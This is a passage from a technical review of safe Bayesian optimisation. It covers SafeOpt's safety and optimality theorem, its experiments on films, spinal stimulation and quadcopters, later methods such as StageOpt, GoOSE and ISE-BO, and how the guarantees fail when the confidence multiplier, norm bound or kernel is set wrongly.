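The reachable set and its optimum can depend strongly on ε. In the eight-setting example, suppose the seed set contains only setting 4. With ε = 0.1, its true value of 2.2 certifies everything up to two units away, which includes setting 6. Setting 6 then certifies 7, because 1.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.1, and 7 certifies 8. The reachable set is settings 2 to 8, and the reachable optimum is 2.6. With ε = 0.3, setting 6 gives a lower bound of only 0.9 at setting 7, which is too low to certify it. The reachable set shrinks to settings 3 to 6, which excludes the best setting, and the reachable optimum falls to 2.2.

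Even exact measurements would not always be enough. Let R be the reachable set for ε = 0, and consider the function

g(x) = the largest value of f(x′) − L d(x′, x) over all x′ in R.

Inside R, g equals f, because f cannot change faster than L allows. Outside R, g is below h, since otherwise the input would belong to R. Because g also has the same Lipschitz constant as f, an experimenter who has measured only inside R cannot tell which of the two is the true function. If it is g, any algorithm that leaves R will violate the constraint. An algorithm that guarantees safety for every function with this Lipschitz constant must therefore stay inside R, and it cannot guarantee finding the global optimum if that lies outside.

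This argument uses only the Lipschitz constant. A kernel encodes more information about f, so the variant that accepts GP bounds can sometimes correctly certify inputs outside the benchmark R.

### The theorem

Suppose f has a bounded RKHS norm and Lipschitz constant L, the noise is bounded, every seed input is safe, and β_t is large enough that all confidence intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether anyone can satisfy these conditions in practice is a separate matter. Let t* be the smallest whole number for which

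t*/(β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²).

Here γ_t is the information gain, the most that t readings can reveal about f under the GP model, s² is the noise variance, and |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of inputs in the reachable set for ε = 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

- every query is safe, so f(x_t) ≥ h for all t;
- from t* onwards, the recommended input has a value of at least f*_ε − ε.

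The failure probability δ covers the whole run and both statements.

The proof assumes that every interval contains f, which fails with probability at most δ. Safety then follows by induction. If x′ is in S_t, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies

h ≤ ℓ_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The second inequality holds because ℓ_t(x) is a true lower bound, and the third because of the Lipschitz constant.

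To prove near-optimality, Sui and colleagues divide the run into stages within which the safe set stays the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the details for a version with several constraints. The argument below is for one function.

1. **Candidates disappear.** During a stage, upper bounds can only fall and the largest lower bound can only rise. No input can newly become an expander or a potential maximiser, so the width of the queried interval never increases.
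2. **Widths shrink.** A query with standard deviation σ has an interval no wider than 2β_t^{1/2}σ, and its reading carries ½ log(1 + σ²/s²) of information. If the prior variance is at most 1, the squared width is at most Cβ_t times this information. All the squared widths up to time t therefore add up to at most Cβ_tγ_t. After n queries in the same stage, the latest width is the smallest of the n, so it is at most √(Cβ_tγ_t/n).
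3. **The safe set grows or is complete.** After enough queries, every width in G_t ∪ M_t is at most ε. Suppose a reachable input is still missing from S_t. Then some x in S_t and some x′ outside it satisfy f(x) − ε − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. Since u_t(x) is at least f(x), x is an expander. Its width is therefore at most ε and its lower bound at least f(x) − ε, which is high enough to certify x′. The safe set must grow, unless it already contains the whole of R̄_ε(S_0).
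4. **The stages run out.** Every certified input belongs to R̄_0(S_0), because certification uses lower bounds that never exceed f. Each stage that ends adds at least one input, so there are at most |R̄_0(S_0)| expansions. This gives the factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 in the theorem.
5. **The recommendation is good.** At the end, the best input x* in S_t is a potential maximiser, so its lower bound is at least f(x*) − ε. The recommended input has the highest lower bound of all, so its true value is at least that high too.

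The variant that also accepts GP bounds has a similar theorem, in which |D| replaces |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1. Inputs outside the Lipschitz reachable set may now enter the safe set, so only the total number of inputs limits the number of expansions.

The theorem's bound is too loose to help plan an experiment. For a reachable set of 1,000 inputs, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, t* would be about 14 million, even with intervals only two standard deviations either side of the mean (β = 4) and an information gain of only 20. The bound is this large partly because step 4 allows for inputs joining the safe set one at a time, when in practice a single reading often certifies many. The theorem does establish that SafeOpt cannot get stuck permanently before it has certified everything within reach.

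### Random functions and two simpler rules

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two algorithms that query the input with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), μ(x) + β_t^{1/2}σ(x). GP-UCB searches all of D for this input and ignores safety. SAFE-UCB searches only the inputs that pass SafeOpt's safety test.

For the first test, they drew 100 random functions from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 × 50 grid over a square. They ran each algorithm from 100 random safe starting points per function, with 100 queries per run. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the reachable optimum for ε = 0 and the best value queried so far.

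SafeOpt had lower average regret than SAFE-UCB. GP-UCB's regret was negative because it could find maxima outside the reachable set, but some of its queries were unsafe. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB were very unlikely to query below the threshold.

SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, and the eight-setting example shows how this happens. The highest upper bound in the safe set is 2.4, at setting 4, so SAFE-UCB measures there. If the intervals are correct and nested, this bound stays at or above the true value of 2.2, while the upper bounds at settings 5 and 6 stay at or below 2.1 and 1.8. SAFE-UCB therefore keeps measuring setting 4. Unless those readings happen to raise the lower bound at setting 6 from 0.8 to 1.5, setting 7 never enters the safe set and SAFE-UCB cannot reach setting 8.

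In ordinary optimisation, ignoring setting 6 would be correct, since it can't be the best. With a safety constraint, a mediocre input can be the only route to a better one. SAFE-UCB gives it no credit for this, while SafeOpt keeps it as a candidate because it is an expander. (GP-UCB would have gone straight to setting 8, whose interval extends down to −0.5. In this example it would have been lucky.)

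*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) deals with the same problem by exploring first. Its algorithm measures random inputs from the seed set until the optimum is in the safe set with high probability, and only then follows the upper-bound rule. This works only if measurements in the seed set are informative enough to certify the optimum, however far away it is.

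SafeOpt's theorem covers only the final recommendation, so a run may spend most of its queries on poor but informative inputs. When each query is a stimulation given to a patient, the average response during the search matters too. Amani and colleagues prove that their algorithm's average shortfall from the optimum tends to zero, a guarantee that SafeOpt lacks.

The random functions were an easy test of safety because they came from the same kind of GP that the algorithms assumed, and the Lipschitz constant came from the slopes of other functions drawn from that GP. The test therefore confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but does not show how well it works with a wrong kernel. Fiedler and colleagues note that the 2015 paper does not report its precise experimental settings, and they infer that it used a heuristic for the confidence intervals instead of the value in the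 theorem.

### Film ratings and spinal stimulation

The second test used the MovieLens-100k data, which contain ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users for 1,682 films. The task was to find films a user likes without recommending any that the user rated below the average of all ratings. This safety constraint is mild, but it sets a minimum value for every choice, as SafeOpt requires.

To build a GP, Sui and colleagues first used the ratings of training users to describe each film and each training user by a vector of 20 numbers. They then fitted a normal distribution to the user vectors. They modelled a new user's rating of a film as vᵀr plus noise, where v is the film's vector and r is the user's unknown vector. Since r has a normal distribution, the ratings of all films form a GP with a linear kernel, and each rating the user gives improves the predictions for similar films.

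In one run the only seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. These were the first four recommendations of each algorithm:

| Algorithm | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars*, *Heavy Metal* |
| SAFE-UCB | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek*, *Raiders of the Lost Ark* |
| GP-UCB | *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave*, *So I Married an Axe Murderer* |

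The user had rated all of these above the threshold except the last. Over 300 recommendations, GP-UCB first recommended an unsafe film considerably sooner than SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB, which did so only very rarely. SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable set than SAFE-UCB. When the runs continued after violations, GP-UCB explored practically all of the reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating. The algorithms could not be distinguished by regret, because there were only five possible ratings and every algorithm soon found a film with the top score.

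The third test, the medical one, used recordings of leg muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries during 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. The results resembled those for films. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The two safe algorithms had very similar average responses, both clearly higher than GP-UCB's.

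The evidence that SafeOpt finds better inputs than SAFE-UCB comes from the random functions, where local optima could trap SAFE-UCB, and not from either application. On the real data, SafeOpt explored at most a slightly larger area than SAFE-UCB, and the only clear difference was between the algorithms with a safety test and the one without.

Both applications also replayed recorded data, so the algorithms made no live recommendations to users and gave no rat additional stimulation. In the film test, the algorithms could choose only films that the user had already rated, which excluded any films the user had avoided. In the medical test, Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the same recorded stimulations. A therapist starting with a new patient has no such data and would have to choose the lengthscales before knowing which configurations hurt. Three years later, in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian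 Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tested a modified algorithm live, using it to choose stimulation patterns for a paralysed patient over ten weeks.

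## Later algorithms: better ways to enlarge the safe set

SafeOpt keeps enlarging the safe set until it has certified every input it can reach, even if the new inputs cannot be the best. On a real system, every measurement takes time and either wears the equipment or causes a patient discomfort. Most later algorithms therefore change the rule for deciding which measurements are worth taking to enlarge the safe set.

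### Finding expanders without a Lipschitz constant

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) introduced the version of SafeOpt mentioned earlier that needs no Lipschitz constant. This version finds expanders by adding an artificial, noise-free reading at the upper confidence bound.

In the earlier example, a single reading of 2 at x = 0 gives a safe set from −0.95 to 0.95. At x = 0.5 the upper bound is 2.54. Adding this value as an artificial reading moves the right-hand boundary to 1.78, so 0.5 is an expander. The test is lenient because it uses the highest plausible reading, however unlikely.

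Testing whether an input is an expander requires recomputing the model. The algorithm only needs the most uncertain input among the expanders and potential maximisers, so the program first finds the widest interval among the potential maximisers. It then tests only safe inputs with wider intervals, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander, usually after a few tests at most.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a small commercial quadcopter that had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. They tuned two controller gains, one for position error and one for speed, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the vehicle. The performance score penalised position error, motion and control effort, and no controller was allowed to score much worse than the initial one. The threshold had to be below the initial score, because with a threshold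 exactly at that score the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring setting as safe.

The first three measurements were close to the seed. The algorithm then sampled the safe set coarsely to expand it, and finally concentrated on the best settings. None of the 30 experiments fell below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth, whereas the initial one had been poor. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started at the corner of the range where the model was most uncertain, and the gains there make the vehicle unstable.

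### Separate limits for safety and performance

That experiment treated poor performance and danger as the same thing. This worked because an unstable quadcopter also scores badly, but a controller can track its target well and still be dangerous. SafeOpt-MC (short for "multiple constraints") therefore gives each safety limit its own function and confidence intervals.

An input is in the safe set only if it satisfies every safety limit. The potential maximisers depend only on the performance function f, and the expanders depend only on the safety functions. The algorithm measures whichever of these candidates has the widest confidence interval for any of the functions. The theorem for SafeOpt still holds, but with a larger information gain, because each experiment now returns several readings.

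Berkenkamp and colleagues showed why the separation matters by tuning a more sophisticated controller on the same quadcopter. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the vehicle corrects an error, and a damping ratio. They measured performance by the average tracking error during the one-metre move. When they constrained only this error, the algorithm started from a time constant of 0.9 and certified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Such aggressive settings amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended with a serious crash.

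They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, since a quadcopter that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. The limit was tight, because the manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4. This time the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous time constants and tried higher damping, which allowed a slightly faster response within the limit. A better acquisition function would not have prevented the earlier crash, because the safety function used then did not measure the danger.

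Comparing interval widths across functions depends on the units. Suppose the interval for grip force is 20 newtons wide and the one for comfort is 3 points wide. The algorithm then chooses an input to learn about force. Recording force in kilonewtons would shrink its interval to 0.02, and the algorithm would choose an input to learn about comfort instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing each width by the function's prior standard deviation.

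### Speed, time and other machines as context

The easiest way to enlarge a safe set is to use measurements from other conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the quadcopter to fly a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second, then tested how fast it could go. They added speed to the kernel as a context and repeatedly chose the highest speed for which they could already certify a setting as safe under the model. The vehicle reached 1.8 metres per second within its limits on tracking error and rotation. Aggressive settings were best at low speed but unsafe at high speed, where the vehicle began to lag behind its target.

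TVSafeOpt, from *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024), treats time as a context by adding it to the kernel, so that old readings gradually lose their influence. With a squared exponential kernel over time, a single reading of 2 keeps its own setting certified for 0.95 time lengthscales, by the same calculation as for distance. After that, the setting leaves the safe set unless newer readings support it. If the system changes faster than the kernel allows, settings stay in the safe set after they have become dangerous. The algorithm's guarantee of finding a near-optimal input applies only once the system has stopped changing.

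The context can also be the identity of a machine. In collaborative safe optimisation, engineers tune several similar systems in parallel, and readings from one help certify settings as safe on the others. This depends on a good estimate of how similar the systems are, which is as hard to get here as in the multi-task models described earlier.

### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

Another way round the problem of units is never to compare the two kinds of interval. StageOpt, by Sui and colleagues, splits the budget of T queries into two stages:

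1. For the first T₀ queries, it measures the expander with the widest safety interval and ignores the potential maximisers.
2. For the rest, it measures the safe input with the highest upper confidence bound μ(x) + β_t σ(x) for the performance. (Here β_t itself multiplies the standard deviation, not its square root.)

The second stage can use any other acquisition function in place of the upper bound. The split also suits experiments where safety and performance require different measurements. In a clinical trial, the first stage could consist only of asking the patient whether a stimulation is comfortable.

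Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query in the first stage is safe and the safe set grows to include everything reachable at accuracy ε. Their bound on the number of queries required has the same form as in SafeOpt's theorem, so it is just as loose. For the second stage, they prove that the algorithm finds an input whose value is within a chosen distance ζ of the best in this set.

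The simulations used performance and safety functions drawn from GPs on a 25 × 25 grid. There were 30 combinations of functions, with 10 safe starting points for each and 100 queries per run. The first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for 10 queries, or after 80 queries at the latest. The simulations covered one safety function, three safety functions, and a version in which the only feedback on performance was whether the latest input was better than the one before.

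StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good inputs sooner, though the two were often close. The test suited StageOpt, which was designed for functions that differ in scale, because the safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of the performance function. The constrained expected improvement method of Gelbart and colleagues did much worse. To keep the risk of the whole run at 10%, it had to limit the risk of each query to 0.1%, which made it explore too cautiously to find the optimum.

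The live experiment on spinal stimulation is more impressive. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, a patient with paralysis in all four limbs tried to grip while a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns from comparisons between trials. For each pattern, the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns, and the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

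Well over half of the trials therefore passed before the method overtook the experts. The experiment included only one patient and no comparison with SafeOpt, so it shows that the method is feasible but not that two stages are better than one. It also assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same, but ten weeks of gripping exercises might improve the grip by themselves, which could explain part of the late gain.

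### Expanding only where a suggestion requires it

StageOpt explores the whole reachable region even if the best input is already in the seed set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause illustrate this in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* with a one-dimensional function whose maximum is already known to be safe. StageOpt still makes many measurements close to the safety limit, far from the maximum.

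Their algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), starts from the other end. It takes suggestions from any ordinary optimiser that ignores safety, and measures the safety function only as far as it needs to in order to judge them. It maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains the inputs that the lower confidence bounds certify, and only these may be measured. The optimistic set contains every input that could still become certifiable if the safety function were as high as its upper bounds allow, apart from an accuracy margin ε. The procedure is:

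1. The optimiser suggests an input from the optimistic set.
2. If the input is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE measures it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful they would be as stepping stones, for instance by the length of the path through them to the suggestion.
4. It finds the highest-ranked stepping stone that a good reading inside the pessimistic set could certify. Of the inputs that could provide such a reading, it measures the most uncertain one.
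5. It updates both sets and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the suggestion is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case the optimiser makes a new suggestion.

GoOSE also certifies inputs more quickly than SafeOpt. If certifying one input is enough to certify its neighbour, which is enough to certify the next input, and so on, GoOSE adds the whole chain to the safe set at once, while SafeOpt adds one link per iteration.

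With probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE measures only safe inputs. Its bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, because in the worst case the optimiser suggests inputs all over the domain and GoOSE has to explore everything. How many measurements it saves in practice depends on which inputs the optimiser suggests.

Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with GP-UCB, which in the earlier tests measured wherever the upper bound was highest, regardless of safety. On 40 one-input and 10 two-input functions drawn from GPs, the combination had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger with two inputs, where the boundary of the safe set is longer and more of it is irrelevant. Average regret counts every exploratory measurement as a loss, which favours GoOSE.

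They also simulated a rover finding a path across Mars without driving up slopes that are too steep. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25. Using terrain models of 16 sites, they ran 64 scenarios on maps more than a kilometre across. The baseline was an earlier safe exploration method that cannot take a destination into account. GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as this baseline to find its first safe path, and 38% of the computing time per iteration. A rival method that does use the destination needed 38% of the samples but more than five times the baseline's computing time, and it is not guaranteed to find a path even when one exists. It needed much less driving, though, at 0.7% of the baseline's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE.

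### Scoring a query by what it reveals about safety

All the rules so far pick the input where the safety function is most uncertain, within some chosen group of inputs. That uncertainty is only a proxy for how much a measurement would help determine whether other inputs are safe. Bottero et al. score each measurement by how much it would help determine this.

Let p be the probability that an input z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable:

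H(z) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The score of a measurement at x is the largest expected fall in this entropy at any input z:

a(x) = max over z of [H(z) − expected H(z) after a reading at x].

The input x has to be in the safe set, but z can be anywhere. The expectation has no closed form, so Bottero replaces H(z) by

log 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π log 2)),

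where μ and σ belong to the safety function. This is very close to the true entropy and makes the expectation exact. It also makes the score a smooth formula in x and z, so the algorithm can search a continuous range instead of a grid.

In the example with a single reading of 2, the input z = 1.5 has a 25% chance of being unsafe and an entropy of 0.558 nats by either formula. A noise-free reading at x = 0.95, the edge of the safe set, would give 0.31 nats of information about whether z is safe, while one at x = 0.5 would give 0.17. The reading at 0.95 would give only 0.20 nats about whether 0.95 itself is safe, so it scores well mainly because of what it reveals about inputs outside the safe set.

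The rule also accounts for noise. SafeOpt chooses queries only by how uncertain the function is, so it measures both sides of the range about equally often even when readings on one side are much noisier. The information score directs more measurements to the less noisy side, where each one gives more information. In tests with nine and ten inputs and a different noise level on each side, the rule found better safe inputs than StageOpt-like exploration with the same number of queries.

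With constant noise the advantage is smaller. On 100 random functions of two inputs, the rule certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt with its best Lipschitz constant, but only about as much as the Lipschitz-free expander rule of Berkenkamp and colleagues. It also did about as well as StageOpt at exploring controller settings for a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The evidence against guessing a Lipschitz constant is clearer. Bottero used the safety function e^(−x) + 0.05, which rises steeply to the left and flattens just above the threshold on the right. StageOpt soon ran out of expanders on the right when the constant was too large. When it was too small, nearly every input counted as an expander, so StageOpt wasted measurements on the left.

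*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds the search for the best input. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, gives each safe input two scores, one for the information a measurement there would provide about safety and one for the information about the value of the safe optimum. It then measures the input with the highest score of either kind. Because both scores are amounts of information, comparing them is more natural than comparing quantities in different units, though the comparison still works best when the two functions have similar scales. On a finite domain, ISE-BO eventually certifies every reachable input as safe and learns the optimum among them to any chosen accuracy.

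ISE-BO only matched SafeOpt, both in 50 runs on random functions of two inputs and on a simulated rotating pendulum. Comparing ISE-BO with a version that scored only information about the optimum was more informative. That version did well when f and q were the same function, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place for the optimum. It did very badly when f and q were independent, because its score did not favor measuring unpromising inputs at the edge.

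ISE-BO did have an advantage on a one-dimensional function built to be difficult. The seed was at 0, there was a local optimum at −2.5, and the best region lay to the right of a stretch from 0 to 2.3 where the function almost touched the safety threshold. ISE-BO learned the left side first and then gradually crossed the stretch. SafeOpt took longer unless its Lipschitz constant was well chosen, and the version without a safety score spent most of its time at the local optimum.

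### Aiming at targets outside the safe set

*Transductive Active Learning* treats all of this as one problem with two sets of inputs. The sample space S contains the inputs one may measure, and the target space A contains those one wants to know about. In safe optimisation, S is the safe set and A can include uncertified inputs. The main rule chooses the x in S whose reading is most informative about the function's values on A. A variant minimises the sum of the variances in A, much like the IMSPE rule described earlier but with freely chosen targets. If A contains all of S and the noise is constant, the main rule reduces to measuring where the variance is largest.

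How much the algorithm explores depends on the choice of A. If A is everything outside the safe set, the algorithm tries to enlarge the safe set in all directions. If A is the set of potential maximisers, including uncertified ones, the algorithm stops exploring towards a region as soon as that region can no longer contain the optimum.

The theory also describes what no amount of safe measurement can achieve. After n readings, the variance at a target x is at most

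η²(x) + C γ_{A,S}(n)/√n.

Here γ_{A,S}(n) is the most information that n readings in S can give about A, and C is a constant. For the usual kernels, the second term shrinks to zero as n grows, and shrinks faster when A is small. The first term, η²(x), is the variance that would remain even if we knew the function perfectly everywhere in S.

For example, consider one input dimension and the kernel exp(−d/ℓ), which describes rough functions, where d is the distance between two inputs. If the safety function is known exactly throughout a safe interval, the variance at a distance d beyond its edge is 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ). At half a lengthscale, the variance is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.80. With α = 0.05, an input there can pass the safety test only if the safety function is at least 2.2 at the edge. If it is 1 at the edge, further measurements inside the interval cannot help certify that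 input, and the algorithm has to advance in smaller steps. The squared exponential kernel is the opposite extreme, with functions so smooth that exact knowledge of any interval would determine them everywhere. This is a good reason not to trust its long-range predictions on a real machine.

In simulations with a small target space inside a larger sample space, both rules reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than measuring where the variance was largest. The advantage grew as the targets took up less of the domain. *Transductive Active Learning* also reports state-of-the-art results in safe Bayesian optimisation.

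### A wide plain and a narrow promising region

A hypothetical example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the seed lies on the edge of a wide plain where every setting is safe but none performs well. The best settings are in a narrow region on the other side of the seed, behind a strip where the safety function comes close to the threshold. Certifying the plain takes 60 measurements, crossing the strip takes 20, and the budget is 100.

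SafeOpt surveys the plain first and the strip last because it measures the input with the widest interval. An input is in the safe set only if its lower bound is at least zero, so half the width of its interval can't exceed its predicted safety value. In the strip, where the prediction might be 0.1, a certified input's interval can be at most 0.2 wide. At the edge of the plain, the prediction might be 1.3 and the interval 2.5 wide. If f has the same kernel, its intervals follow the same pattern.

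SafeOpt over-explores here, because it keeps measuring the plain even after the readings of f have shown that no point there can be the best. With a budget of 70 measurements, it would never reach the best region. If the plain had two dimensions instead of one, certifying it as safe could take hundreds of measurements.

StageOpt explores in the same order and then has 20 measurements left for optimising. Its stopping rule can also end the first stage too early. Suppose the safety function is 0.1 in the strip and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. To certify an input there with a margin of two standard deviations, the algorithm has to reduce the standard deviation of its estimate to 0.05, which takes about 16 readings in nearly the same place. The safe set may not grow during those readings. If so, a rule that ends the first stage after 10 queries without growth would end it before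 the strip is certified, and the second stage would optimise over the plain. The safe set can still grow during the second stage, but Sui and colleagues consider this unlikely.

GoOSE's behaviour depends on the model of f. If f varies slowly and already rises towards the strip, the optimiser suggests inputs on the far side, and GoOSE crosses the strip with 20 measurements and has 80 left. If f varies quickly, the readings near the seed give no information about either side. The upper bounds are then equally high over the unmeasured plain and beyond the strip, so the first suggestions may well lead across the plain.

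Goal-directed exploration can also do worse than SafeOpt if the strip is impassable. GoOSE stops trying to cross the strip only after measuring the approach to within ε, which takes many readings when ε is small. If the run ends at that point, it has produced almost no information about the plain, where SafeOpt might have found a modest improvement.

ISE-BO is less likely to leave the strip until last, because a measurement can settle whether a doubtful input is safe even where the intervals are narrow. But its safety score ignores f, so learning that a useless setting is safe can score as highly as learning that a promising one is. A transductive rule aimed at the potential maximisers would stop targeting the plain once the upper bounds for f there fell below the best lower bound. Like GoOSE, this rule relies on the model of f being right at unmeasured inputs.

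Mapping the full safe set is not always wasted effort, because the set depends on the safety function and not on the objective f. An engineer who has tuned a machine for higher output can start from the same map when later tuning it for lower noise.

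## What the safety guarantee assumes, and when it fails

SafeOpt, StageOpt, GoOSE and ISE-BO choose their queries differently, but all of them certify inputs with confidence bounds. If the bounds are wrong, no choice of queries can be relied on to keep the run safe. The guarantee is an argument with six premises:

1. Every input in the seed set is safe.
2. The safety function belongs to the RKHS of the GP's kernel, with the hyperparameters that the GP uses.
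3. The function's norm in that space is at most B, and the user knows B.
4. The noise is no worse than the user assumes.
5. If the algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant L, the function never changes faster than L allows.
6. The multiplier β_t is large enough for the confidence intervals to hold at every input and every step.

Every query in the run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the noise alone, because the function is fixed. If the experimenter could repeat the whole search many times on the same machine with fresh noise, the share of runs with an unsafe query would be at most δ.

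The assumption that the seed inputs are safe is usually the least doubtful, because most machines already run at some setting. But SafeOpt cannot correct a mistake in the seed. It starts the lower end of each seed input's confidence interval at the threshold h and never lowers it, so an input wrongly listed as safe stays in the safe set however low its readings are.

### How wide the intervals have to be

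In the original SafeOpt theorem, the intervals extend β_t^{1/2} standard deviations either side of the mean, with

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ).

For t = 10, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of γ_t = 1, the second term is about 44,600. The 2B term therefore hardly matters unless B is huge, and the intervals extend 211 standard deviations each way. This information gain is low, since a single reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 can already carry 2.3 nats. If the single reading of 2 in the example had this much noise, the lower bound at the measured input would be −19, too low to certify even that input.

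Programmers therefore replaced the formula with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues found multipliers of 2, 3 and 4 in published work, and knew of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid value. According to Stenger and colleagues, most applications in controller tuning use a constant such as 2 or 3. If the GP model is correct, a band of two standard deviations contains the function at any one input with a probability of about 95%. SafeOpt's guarantee requires a band that contains the function at all inputs throughout the run, which is a much stronger condition. The user also can't find a good multiplier by trial and error, because failed trials would violate the safety constraint.

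A much smaller valid multiplier exists. Fiedler's group derived it from results in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

Here β_t, rather than its square root, multiplies the standard deviation. λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The log-determinant is twice the information in the actual readings, so it can be computed, whereas γ_t is a maximum over all possible sets of readings and is hard to evaluate. Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt.

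With one reading, δ = 0.05 and R = √λ = 0.1, the formula gives β = B + 3.3, so the width of the confidence interval now depends largely on the norm bound B. In the example, the reading of 2 certifies inputs as safe up to 0.32 lengthscales away if B = 2.5 and up to 0.11 if B = 10. If B = 20, the lower bound is negative even at the measured input, so exploration cannot begin. The usual constant β = 2 would certify inputs up to 0.82 lengthscales away.

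### Testing the wrong multiplier and the wrong norm

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether a band with β = 2 contains the function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings from each, and gave the GP the correct kernel. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so β = 2 worked well for some functions and very badly for others. The test was demanding because the readings covered only a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold.

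They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function for each of three choices of multiplier. The Lipschitz constant was 10% above the function's steepest slope, so it could not cause any violations. With β = 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe query. With the valid formula, δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, no runs did. With the same formula and δ but a norm bound of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, although δ should have limited the number to about 100.

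This function was the worst of the 100 in their full comparison, so its counts are not typical. The table gives the results for all 100. "Performance" is how far the value at the recommended input rises from the threshold towards the true maximum.

| Multiplier | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
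| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With a norm bound of 2.5, the average risk over all the functions stayed within the permitted 1%. But an engineer has only one machine, and it may correspond to the function with a 13% risk. A generous bound is not a good solution either. Setting the bound to twice the correct norm made no run safer in this test, and it stopped more than two thirds of the runs before they began.

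The user therefore needs a fairly accurate value of B, and Fiedler's group found no way to get one from ordinary engineering knowledge. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that weights rapid fluctuations heavily, which explains what a large norm means but doesn't supply a number. Other formulas approximate the norm from the function's values at finitely many inputs, but they require exact values and generally approach the norm from below, while safety requires an upper bound.

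The theorem's guarantee does not cover a constant multiplier chosen by habit. Fiedler and colleagues do not claim that such a multiplier is useless, however. Constant multipliers have worked in many experiments, and moderate caution may be enough where a crash only wastes a run.

### When the kernel is wrong

The theorem requires the function to belong to the kernel's function space. Common kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, but the function itself can still lie outside the space, even with the right type of kernel. For example, under a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, a bell-shaped bump with a lengthscale below 0.71ℓ has an infinite norm. If the engineer overestimates the lengthscale by half, there may be no value of B large enough.

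A wrong lengthscale is a less serious problem with Matérn kernels. With the Matérn 3/2 kernel and one input, quadrupling the lengthscale leaves the function in the kernel's function space but can multiply its norm by up to eight, so a norm bound that was correct for the original kernel may be far too low.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with Matérn kernels, giving the GP four times the true lengthscale. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Both are far above the permitted 1%. Using a fifth of the true lengthscale reduced performance more than the overestimate. When they fitted a squared exponential kernel to rougher Matérn functions with the correct lengthscale, performance hardly changed, although the guarantee's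 premise was false. In practice, the lengthscale seems to matter more than the type of kernel.

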